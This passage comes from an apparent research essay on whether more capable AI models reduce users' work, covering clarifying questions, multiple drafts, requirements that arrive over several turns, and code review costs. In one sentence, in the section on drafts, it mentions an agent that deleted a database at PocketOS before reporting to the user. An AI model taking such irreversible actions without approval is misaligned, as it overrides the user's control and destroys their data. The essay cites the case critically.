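Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to ask better questions. They rewarded it for asking answerable questions and for asking about the kinds of information most closely linked to success, above all what exactly had gone wrong. They penalized generic questions and ones that the report already answered. A separate coding agent received the answers and attempted the repair.

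| Who asked the questions | Repairs that succeeded | Questions per task | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | – | – |

The small model matched GPT-5 with about two fifths fewer questions. Its questions were no more answerable than GPT-5's, so its advantage seems to come from what it asked about. It asked about the error itself in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. The study may understate what users know, since a developer can often supply details that the original report left out. It may also overstate what they know, because the person replying may not have written the report.

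### Training a model to ask

Rewarding a model whenever a question leads to a good result is a simple way to train it to ask, but the model might have done just as well without asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive helps the agent choose, but asking which airline they prefer only reveals something about the user.

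CLEAT measures what a question adds by running the rest of the conversation both ways. From the same point, and with the same hidden goal, the agent continues several times after asking the question and several times without that prompt, though it may still ask something by itself later. The value of the question is the difference between the average scores:

$$\hat g = \bar U_{\text{ask}} - \bar U_{\text{proceed}}$$

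If the agent scores 0.8 on average after asking and 0.7 without asking, the question is worth 0.1. A small additional network learns to predict this difference, and in use the agent asks whenever the prediction is above zero. The agent learns from the same runs to choose useful questions and act on the answers. The researchers keep measuring the value of questions throughout training because, as the agent improves, it may get more out of an answer or may no longer need one.

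CLEAT's trained agent, based on a model with 4 billion parameters, asked a question on 85.6% of the vague requests in IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague requests with complete ones. Across all requests, it chose correctly between asking and proceeding 83.95% of the time. Since that is lower than its score on vague requests alone, it must have asked unnecessarily on more than 16% of the complete ones.

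Before this training, the same model made the right choice 65.7% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, also without the training, did so 70.1% of the time. In this test, training on the value of questions improved the decision far more than making the model three and a half times larger did. Both models are far weaker than current frontier models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training would improve those.

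CLEAT can subtract a penalty for each question, but the penalty is zero unless the benchmark sets one. With no penalty, the agent should ask even if it expects only a tiny improvement. An agent trained this way may learn which questions improve its work without learning which ones are worth a busy person's time.

### Simulated and real users

These results may overstate how well asking works, because a language model usually plays the user. In LHAW, the simulated user has the missing information and replies at once, whereas a real user may get tired of questions, misremember a file name or have to check with a colleague. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) also used a simulated person, who knew the full goal, because experiments with real people would have cost too much. None of the four open models tested asked a question without being told to, but the prompt had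 told them to name the person's goals directly. When instructed to ask, they identified the goals much better on some kinds of planning puzzle.

Simulated users also talk differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 29% of real customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote when playing a customer. Another model, built to imitate users, included nearly twice as many details, such as order numbers, in each message as people did. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns and real users in 9.8%. An agent that performs well with detailed, cooperative answers may therefore do worse when a user gives a short, vague reply such as "the usual one".

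Neither study measured how often real users don't know an answer or how quickly they tire of questions. Questions are less valuable when users don't know the answer, which lowers $a$, or get tired of being asked, which raises $c$ with every interruption. Real users can also be more helpful than simulated ones. LHAW's simulated user answers only questions about the missing pieces, whereas a person asked about retention dates might add that some of the interviews belong to unfinished work. A comparison between two models tested with the same simulated user can still hold even if both would score lower with real people.

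### Who closes the gap

When a model can't discover a requirement by itself, asking about it can bring the result closer to what the user wants, but the user has to supply the answer. This fits the view that models shift work onto users better than the view that they close the gap. Answering a question beforehand is often better for the user than repairing a finished result. In the first example, a three-minute reply replaces an average of 12 minutes of rework. More capable models could reduce the user's work further by looking up whatever is discoverable and asking only about the rest.

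The evidence that more capable models already ask well is weak. The trained 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer questions than GPT-5, and CLEAT improved a small model's decisions more than extra size did, but both gains came from training aimed at asking. Models given more reasoning effort asked less without adapting well to the situation. Developers who want a model to ask well probably have to train it to do so, and they have to decide how much a minute of the user's time is worth.

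Even a perfectly chosen question can't draw out a preference that the user will form only on seeing the options.

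## Settling what is wanted by looking at drafts

An agent that lists the recordings it plans to delete, before deleting any, gives the user something to react to. A woman who has never thought about unfinished projects may spot an interview she still needs and tell the agent to spare everything from open projects. The agent revises the list and she reads it again. Reviewing drafts this way can get her the right result even if the agent guesses no better than before, because she recognises the problem when she sees the file name, although she couldn't have stated the exception in advance.

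Suppose the first draft suits a share $r$ of users, and each of the others notices the problem with probability $d$ and gets a corrected version. The share who end up with what they want is then

$$r + (1-r)\,d$$

In the invented example, a list of every expired recording suits 60 of the 100 people. If half of the other 40 notice that it is wrong for them, the loop works for 80. Better inference raises $r$, and a draft that is easier to judge raises $d$.

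Requirements also emerge late in real sessions. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who asked a coding agent for a house-hunting app for Kenya. The user first asked for listings, checks on landlords and paid promotion, then gave the app's name and backend requirements in the third message and brought up deployment later. When a language model played the same user, it gave the name, the software and the deployment plan in its first answer. The real user may have had some of this in mind from the start, but tests with such simulated users skip the stage where drafts could help someone decide.

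### Better drafts and different drafts

A more capable model may write better drafts without covering more readings of the request. Three polished lists of every expired recording still suit only the 60 people who want all of those recordings deleted. If each draft follows a different reading, two drafts suit 90 people and three suit all 100. The table shows how many people find a suitable draft, assuming everyone looks at all the drafts and recognises the right one.

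| How the agent picks its drafts | One draft | Two drafts | Three drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest reading | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| At random, with odds of 90/8/2 | 57 | 64 | 67 |
| At random, with odds of 60/30/10 | 46 | 68 | 79 |
| A different reading each time, commonest first | 60 | 90 | 100 |

An agent that picks at random wastes some drafts on repeats, and it wastes more if it leans heavily towards the commonest reading.

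To get this coverage, the user has to look at the drafts. If the agent shows one list at a time, starting with the most common reading, and users stop when they see the right one, they look at 1.5 lists on average. At two minutes a list, that takes three minutes, as long as answering a question in the previous section's example. Looking at all three lists would take each user six minutes.

Some people also give up early. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) assumes that after each answer a user asks for another with probability 0.8. At that rate, 24 of the 30 people who want unfinished work spared would reach the second list and about six of the ten who want an archive would reach the third, so three different drafts would serve about 90 people. The paper counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so three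 polished versions of the same list would count as one draft.

### How varied models' drafts are

Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers from each of 20 models to requests that allow many good answers, such as recommending a car or telling a riddle. GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers. For example, Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.7 different answers with 2 billion parameters and 3.0 with 27 billion. The smaller Gemma also scored higher on a combined measure of variety and quality, with 4.6 out of 10 against 3.8. Meta's smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but its combined score was lower than the largest Llama's, so some of its variety was of little use.

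These models are old, but three of them roughly matched the variety of eight human writers when the researchers asked for a different answer and left the earlier ones in the conversation. Telling a model to be original worked much less well. An agent meant to cover several readings of a request should therefore write each draft with the previous ones in its context.

Switching to another company's model may add less variety than expected. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. Different models' answers to the same open-ended request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

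In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores overstate how similar the answers are. Answers to one prompt share a topic and a style, so even those with different ideas can score as similar. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original study crossed that level two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains.

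Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, while many other images, such as pickpockets and glaciers, appeared less often. Across twelve topics, more inventive prompts cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

One-word answers can be compared without measuring how similar they are. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one item from each of 95 categories and to pick any word. In 28 of these 96 tests, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly chose the same second one. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. A user who asks a second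 model for an alternative may therefore get the same one as everyone else.

Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh had human answers to compare. Newer releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen tended to give more conventional answers, but Claude's fifth generation reversed that pattern. Parikh found no overall trend across releases after accounting for model tier. More capable models don't reliably give users a wider or narrower range of answers to choose from.

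*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models give less varied answers in a format meant for software than in chat. An agent that generates its options in such a format before showing them to the user may therefore offer a narrower choice than the same model would in conversation.

None of these studies counted how many readings of an ambiguous request the drafts covered. A model might write ten very different metaphors and still never propose archiving the recordings. But the results suggest that asking the same model again, with no record of its earlier drafts, is a poor way to find the less common readings.

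### Better models and better requests

People who get a more capable model may also change what they ask for. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by describing it to an image model. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model that rewrote their requests without their knowledge. Software scored how closely the results matched the target.

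People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target by 0.0164 on the similarity score, about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out why, the researchers ran the requests written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. With $Q_{ij}$ for the average score when model $i$ receives requests written for model $j$, the gain splits into two parts:

$$Q_{33} - Q_{22} = \underbrace{(Q_{32} - Q_{22})}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{(Q_{33} - Q_{32})}_{\text{better requests}}$$

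The better model accounted for 0.0084 of the improvement and the better requests for 0.0079, about half each. People using DALL-E 3 wrote requests that were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew with successive attempts. Their requests gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only with a model that could use it.

The automatic rewriting by GPT-4 erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details that the person hadn't asked for or slightly changed the meaning. Filling gaps in a request without telling the user may therefore be risky, although GPT-4 is old and its additions might have pleased someone who just wanted an attractive picture.

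Whether a better model saves the user effort is less clear. Jahani and colleagues describe the user's choice with a simple formula. If $\theta$ is the model's capability, $s$ the user's skill and $k$ the cost of each unit of effort, the best amount of effort is

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\theta s}\ln\left(\frac{\theta s}{k}\right)$$

They conclude that effort rises with capability, but their formula gives that result only while $\theta s$ is below about $2.7k$. Above that, a better model lets the user do less. With $k = 0.1$, the best effort falls from 3.7 units at $\theta s = 0.27$ to 2.3 at $\theta s = 1$, while the quality of the result rises from 63% to 90% of the maximum. The longer requests in the experiment fit the lower range, where a better model makes extra effort worthwhile.

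The participants could see what they were supposed to produce, so the experiment shows how drafts help people describe a known goal, not how well drafts help them discover one. Everyone also had to make ten attempts, so people with the better model could not save time by stopping early.

### When requirements arrive in pieces

The loop works only if the model can combine what the user says across several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one task, a simulated user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, then gives the purchase price, repair costs and rise in value over several messages. The study tested fifteen models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

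On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93% to 46%. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. Scores fell even when the instructions came in just two messages, and models that reason at length before answering did no better.

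Most of the damage was to consistency. The 90th-percentile score across runs of the same task fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on that solution after the user had supplied the missing facts. An early draft can therefore help the user see what is missing but mislead the model in later turns.

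Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation and giving all the requirements in one message, which the user can ask the model to compile. Repeating all earlier requirements in every message recovered only 15% to 20% of the loss. Telling the model in its instructions that details might come later barely helped.

Newer models still have the problem, though it is somewhat smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found an average drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. According to *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), changing the training or the way software manages the conversation can also reduce the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that searching for documents does not remove the loss on questions that require several facts,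 and that the models with the highest scores did not always have the smallest drops.

Forgetting explains little of the drop in these short conversations. When Liu and colleagues added a memory system that stored facts from the conversation, GPT-4o-mini's score rose by only 2.9 points. Rewriting the conversation as one request, which had also helped GPT-5.2, raised it by 20.3 points. They also point out that the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption. A real user might object to the first bad draft, so the test leaves out the most useful part of working from drafts, the user's corrections.

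Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) restored that part in *SWE-INTERACT*. Their simulated developer starts with a vague request, inspects the coding agent's files after each round, criticises the work and adds requirements one at a time. They based its manner on a common type of user in real coding sessions, an experienced developer who writes short, picky messages. The table compares the results on 75 tasks with the results for complete instructions.

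| Model | Solved with complete instructions | Solved with requirements revealed in review | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 2.3 times as high |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 3.5 times as high |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 2.9 times as high |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 2.1 times as high |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks. For GPT-5.5, the computing cost per solved task rose from about $6 to $40. Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, but it had solved fewer tasks to begin with, and a difference that small on 75 tasks could be chance.

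The agents' first plans give some support to the view that more capable models close the gap. From the vague opening request, the best models' plans covered more than 80% of the goals that the simulated developer had not yet revealed, though the model that graded them was somewhat generous. Carrying out those plans was harder. In these longer sessions, forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up about a third of the faults in failed attempts, while misreadings and bad assumptions made up 14%. Another 12% of the faults arose because the simulated developer never mentioned a requirement.

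### What the user needs to know

Recognising a problem in a draft requires some knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session and rated the user's expertise in that task. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she tells the agent which rules a script must enforce and spots the month-end case it handles wrongly.

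Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and the session contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little more.

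When sessions ran into errors, failed tests or complaints from the user, 15% of experts' sessions still reached verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, while more knowledgeable users did so in 5% to 7%. A novice may see from a draft that something is wrong without knowing what to ask for next.

Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, month and estimated value, but these figures can't prove that expertise caused the success. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made the user look less expert. Anthropic also had no record of whether people later used the work.

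Knowing how to program mattered less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Both rates rose over the seven months, but the gap stayed the same. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, leaving most of the execution to the agent.

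### Where drafts fail

Users can't correct a fault they don't see in a draft. A list of file names, for example, may not show that a colleague still needs one of the interviews. In Raghavendra and colleagues' tests, the final code from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 appeared to address more than 90% of the goals, yet most of their solutions failed the final checks. The simulated developer could read the files but could not run the program. Running it would have exposed some of these faults, but a user may not know which cases to try.

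The loop also works only if the action can be delayed until the user responds. An agent can show an email before sending it, or a list of files before deleting them. If it deletes first and reports afterwards, the user's reaction comes too late, as with the deleted database at PocketOS. More capable agents could make previews easier to produce and more accurate, but a preview protects the user only if the agent must wait for the user's approval before acting.

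Slovic's review of constructed preferences gives reason to think users may also become attached to the first version they see. Someone first shown a list of files to delete might approve it, even if she would have chosen to archive them had the agent offered both options. The drafting experiments described here did not vary which interpretation people saw first, so they can't show how often this happens. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, people with the better model kept each request closer to their previous one. That worked well when they could see the target picture, but someone without a target could spend ten attempts improving the wrong idea.

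## How much work it takes to check and repair the results

Somebody has to read a finished result before relying on it, and has to repair it or send it back if it is wrong. Let $s$ be the time a person spends specifying the task, $r$ the time spent reviewing the result, $q$ the chance that the reviewer accepts it, and $f$ the time a repair takes. The average human time per result is then

$$T = s + r + (1-q)\,f$$

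OpenAI's GDPval (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, includes a similar calculation, in which an expert reviews the model's work and does the task by hand if the work isn't good enough. Delegating saves time when $T$ is less than the time the person would need without the model.

Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With a model, the user spends five minutes specifying the task and ten reviewing the result. If she rejects the result, she redoes the task by hand, which takes another 50 minutes. If she accepts half of the results, each task takes her 40 minutes on average, ten fewer than by hand. If a better model raises acceptance to 90%, the average falls to 20 minutes. If she accepted fewer than 30%, she would save time by working without the model.

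Even if she accepted everything, each result would still take 15 minutes. A more capable model would then save her time only if it needed less instruction or its results were quicker to check. Better models should mainly raise $q$ if they shift the work onto users, but they should also lower $s$ if they close the gap.

The formula leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses. To include them, let $w$ be the chance that a result is wrong, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, and $L$ the time lost to a fault that nobody catches:

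$$T = s + r + w\,[\,d f + (1-d)\,L\,]$$

Suppose each fault the user misses adds five hours of work. If 10% of results are wrong and she catches every one, she accepts 90% and the work averages 20 minutes per result. If half are wrong and she catches only a fifth of those, she still accepts 90%, but the average rises to 140 minutes. An acceptance rate is therefore of little use unless someone also counts the mistakes found later.

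### Twice the work at half the price

People may delegate more when delegating takes less effort. The table compares a user who delegates 4 tasks a day to the weaker model with the same user delegating 16 a day to the better one.

| Minutes per day | 4 tasks, 50% accepted | 16 tasks, 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 20 | 80 |
| Reviewing | 40 | 160 |
| Repairing | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 160 | 320 |
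| The same tasks by hand | 200 | 800 |

She now spends half as long on each result but twice as long in total, and reviewing takes up half of that total, up from a quarter. She isn't worse off, since doing 16 tasks by hand would take more than 13 hours, but she now spends most of her time writing instructions and reading results. Her daily total would have fallen only if she had delegated fewer than eight tasks.

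Larger tasks have a similar effect. If the better model also returns longer results that take 30 minutes to review, each one takes 40 minutes of her time in total, as much as with the weaker model. The longer result may still be worth more to her.

### Code that works but that maintainers would reject

The best measurements come from software, because developers record how they review each other's work. A developer proposes a change to shared code in a *pull request*. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, reviews the change and decides whether to *merge* it into the shared code.

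In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a study in which four maintainers judged 296 code changes written by five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects, and the maintainers worked on three of those projects. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

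The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, to allow for disagreement among reviewers. Even after this correction, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

A user who counts every change that passes the tests as acceptable would greatly overestimate $q$. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and a maintainer would merge half of those changes, $q$ is 30%. At that rate, delegating would save no time in the example above.

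The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each change, which was that it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, such as when it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. The share of changes they would merge barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected for poor quality instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

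METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This would suggest that reviewers find relatively more to object to with each release, but the evidence is weak. The difference has a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it was reversed.

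The study also includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so it can't show how many changes by current models a maintainer would accept. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after feedback. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, but someone would have to write those prompts, so an increase in $s$ would offset part of the saving in $r$ and $f$.

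### An early trial of total time

A trial that METR published in 2025 measured $T$ as a whole. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR later wrote that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes this slowdown slightly less surprising.

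The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so its result is out of date. METR's 2026 follow-up suggested that AI made developers faster, but METR did not consider the estimate reliable. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept the tasks where they expected it to help most out of the study, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

### Newer models and stricter reviewers

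Newer models have been held to a stricter standard than passing tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than twenty open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and set the criteria for merging a solution. A solution that fails any of the criteria marked as *blockers* scores zero. The other criteria, such as style and readability, determine how many points a solution gets if it passes every blocker.

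The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to use the context a human contributor would have to infer what the maintainer wants. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the hardest hundred tasks and 13.4% on the hardest fifty.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on *thoroughness*, which covers unstated conditions for correct code that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program, a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in a neighbouring part. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

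A passing solution can lose points for style, so these scores are not acceptance rates. But no solution can score more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts cleared every blocker. Up to about half of its attempts would still have needed more work before a maintainer merged them.

The scores on the two versions of the benchmark give some support to the view that more capable models close the gap. On version 1.1, eight models scored between 44% and 55%. On version 2.0, the two best, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, lost 9 to 11 points, while the other six lost 19 to 27. If version 2.0 was harder because of its unstated conditions, the strongest models were better at inferring them. But the new tasks also require changes to 67% more files, so the weaker models may have struggled with the size of the tasks instead.

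Results are similar outside open-source projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

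The formula shows how much time such a rise could save. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, ten minutes to specify and 30 to review, and the user has to do all of it by hand if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, delegating takes 179 minutes on average, which saves one minute. At 46%, it takes 137 minutes and saves 43. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rate also depends on how well they choose.

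### Review at Google

Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, followed code at Google from when it was written until it was running in the company's products. Google's tools record which parts of a change come from AI. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the AI share of new code rose from 29% to 69%. The study covers 3.52 million changes, and it compares reviews of those written in C++, a language programmers use where speed matters.

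| Compared with human-written changes | AI changes |
|---|---|
| Blocking review threads | 1.92 times as many |
| Review comments | 1.39 times as many |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times as many |
| Time until merged | 1.19 times as long |
| Failed builds | about 1.3 times the rate |
| Reverts after merging | about 0.9 times the rate |

Reviewers raised almost twice as many blocking threads (objections the author has to resolve before merging) on AI changes, yet Google's developers later reverted AI changes slightly less often. Tran and colleagues suggest that automatic checks and reviewers caught the serious errors in time. If so, the low revert rate is partly a result of the extra review work and might rise if reviewers did less. Developers may also have used AI more for changes that were unlikely to cause trouble.

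The figures in the table do not adjust for size, and the median AI change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written changes. If objections rose in proportion to length, an AI change would draw about 2.7 times as many as a human-written one, so reviewers may have objected less often per line of AI code. Reviewers had more to do for each AI change, but not necessarily more for the same amount of software.

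Some problems appeared only after review. Over the year, the amount of computation used by functions written mostly by AI grew about 5% more than that of functions written mostly by people, and their memory use grew about 8% more. The year's data also include older models and simple autocompletion, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the best models of 2026.

### Errors and unstated requirements

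A reviewer may reject a result because it is wrong by any standard or because it breaks a rule that nobody mentioned. Better execution should reduce plain errors. To avoid breaking unstated rules, the model has to get better at inferring them or ask about them, or the user has to write a longer request. No study has sorted a large set of rejections in this way, but several offer partial evidence.

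In an example from Lu and colleagues, a maintainer rejected code from Claude Opus 4.8 that behaved exactly as requested. The request was to create one function for printing warnings and to use it for every warning in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, the model printed the first line with the new function and sent the others straight to the error output. If somebody later changes where the function prints, only the first line will go to the new place, and the maintainer counted this as a blocker. An experienced programmer could have foreseen the objection, so the requirement was discoverable.

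The thoroughness criteria in FrontierCode 2.0 are harder to classify. An agent that fixes a bug in one place and leaves it in another has followed the request as written, so one could call the second fix an unstated requirement. The user, who still has a broken program, would probably call the omission an error. Cognition's published scores do not separate failures on thoroughness from failures on other blockers.

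Of the faults in METR's study, "poor quality" comes closest to missing unstated requirements, because it includes ignoring a project's standards. Failing to solve the problem and breaking other code are mostly plain errors. The match isn't exact, since "poor quality" also includes wordy code, which is a fault under almost any standard. An agent can also fail to solve a problem because the report describing it left out what the user wanted.

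The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, although on average they rated those changes 90% of the way to being acceptable. This suggests that some of what a reviewer wants is particular to that reviewer, so an agent could follow every rule of the project and still have its change rejected.

In the Google study, automatic tools found slightly fewer correctness and safety problems in AI-generated C++ than in human-written code, at 0.94 times the rate. The AI-generated code had more warnings about needless copying of data and about how files depend on one another, and these two categories made up 82% of its excess warnings. Both mostly concern code that works but is slower or harder to maintain, and programmers seldom mention speed or maintainability in a request.

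Stating such requirements helped only a little. Tran and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite 50 functions, each with at least one known efficiency problem. With an ordinary prompt, the new versions averaged 1.26 warnings each. When the prompt named the specific kinds of problem to avoid, the average fell 11%, to 1.12. Naming the problems should have removed most of them if the agent had only lacked the information, so in this small test, much of the difficulty was in carrying out the requirement. The more detailed prompt also raised the study's score for efficient use of the processor and memory by 31%, so the warnings may not capture the whole benefit.

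Reviewers more often point to missing context than to errors. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries. The researchers asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 158 respondents who described such changes as harder, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as undocumented constraints and earlier technical decisions, and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. Respondents could give several reasons. They described their general experience, so the figures don't measure how often either problem led to a rejection.

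These sources suggest that unstated requirements account for a good part of the review work, and that they matter more as models make fewer plain errors. Many of these requirements can be inferred from the surrounding code, so a better model could remove much of this work. The results on FrontierCode 2.0 suggest that the best models have begun to do this.

### What reviewers do differently

The survey by Rahman and colleagues also shows why $r$ may be higher for an AI-written change than for a colleague's. Each person answered the same questions about both kinds of change.

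| Reviewers' answers | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Rewrite part of the code to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Of the respondents, 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. They used about three methods of checking on average for both, but switched to more laborious ones for AI-written changes. Just over half said they sometimes trust a human author's reasoning when the logic is complicated, while only 15% said they trust AI output because it passes the tests. They also gave higher priority to running the code themselves when AI had written it.

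A reviewer who rewrites part of the code to check it is doing some of the work that the model was supposed to save. These are self-reports, though, and people may be describing how they think they should review code. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, found a similar divide in its 2026 survey of more than 1,100 developers. Of those developers, 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, but only 48% said they always checked AI code before committing it.

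### More code than people can read

Reviewers also have more changes to read. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Half said each developer opens at least 25% more pull requests since their company adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests have become larger. More respondents said review has become slower (38%) than faster (25%). Forty-five percent said a shortage of reviewing capacity is now the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

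CodeRabbit, which sells automatic code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people believe that human reviewers can't keep up. The answers are also respondents' impressions. Moreover, reviewers can be in short supply even if each change takes less time to review than before. In the example, the user's review time rose from 40 to 160 minutes a day, although each review still took ten minutes.

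Careful reading is often the first part of review that people drop. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said reviewers understand what a change is for without following every detail, and 11% said reviewers mostly check whether the code runs and passes its tests. A separate report from LeadDev found that 57% of organisations require a person to review everything, but that requirement doesn't show how closely the person reads.

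*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) collects figures from other companies that sell to software teams. Faros AI followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from light to heavy use of AI. The median review took more than five times as long, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Teams with disciplined habits fared no better than the rest. Osmani argues that changes began to go through unread because there were too many to review, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing.

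GitClear, another of these companies, found that people who use AI daily produce about four times as much code as people who don't, but only about 12% more than they produced a year earlier. Osmani concludes that developers get roughly a tenth more value but have four times as much code to review, but the two figures have different baselines. Many of the daily users probably wrote a lot of code before they adopted AI, so their reviewers may not have four times as much to review as they used to. Even the 12% may be partly due to stronger developers being more likely to use AI.

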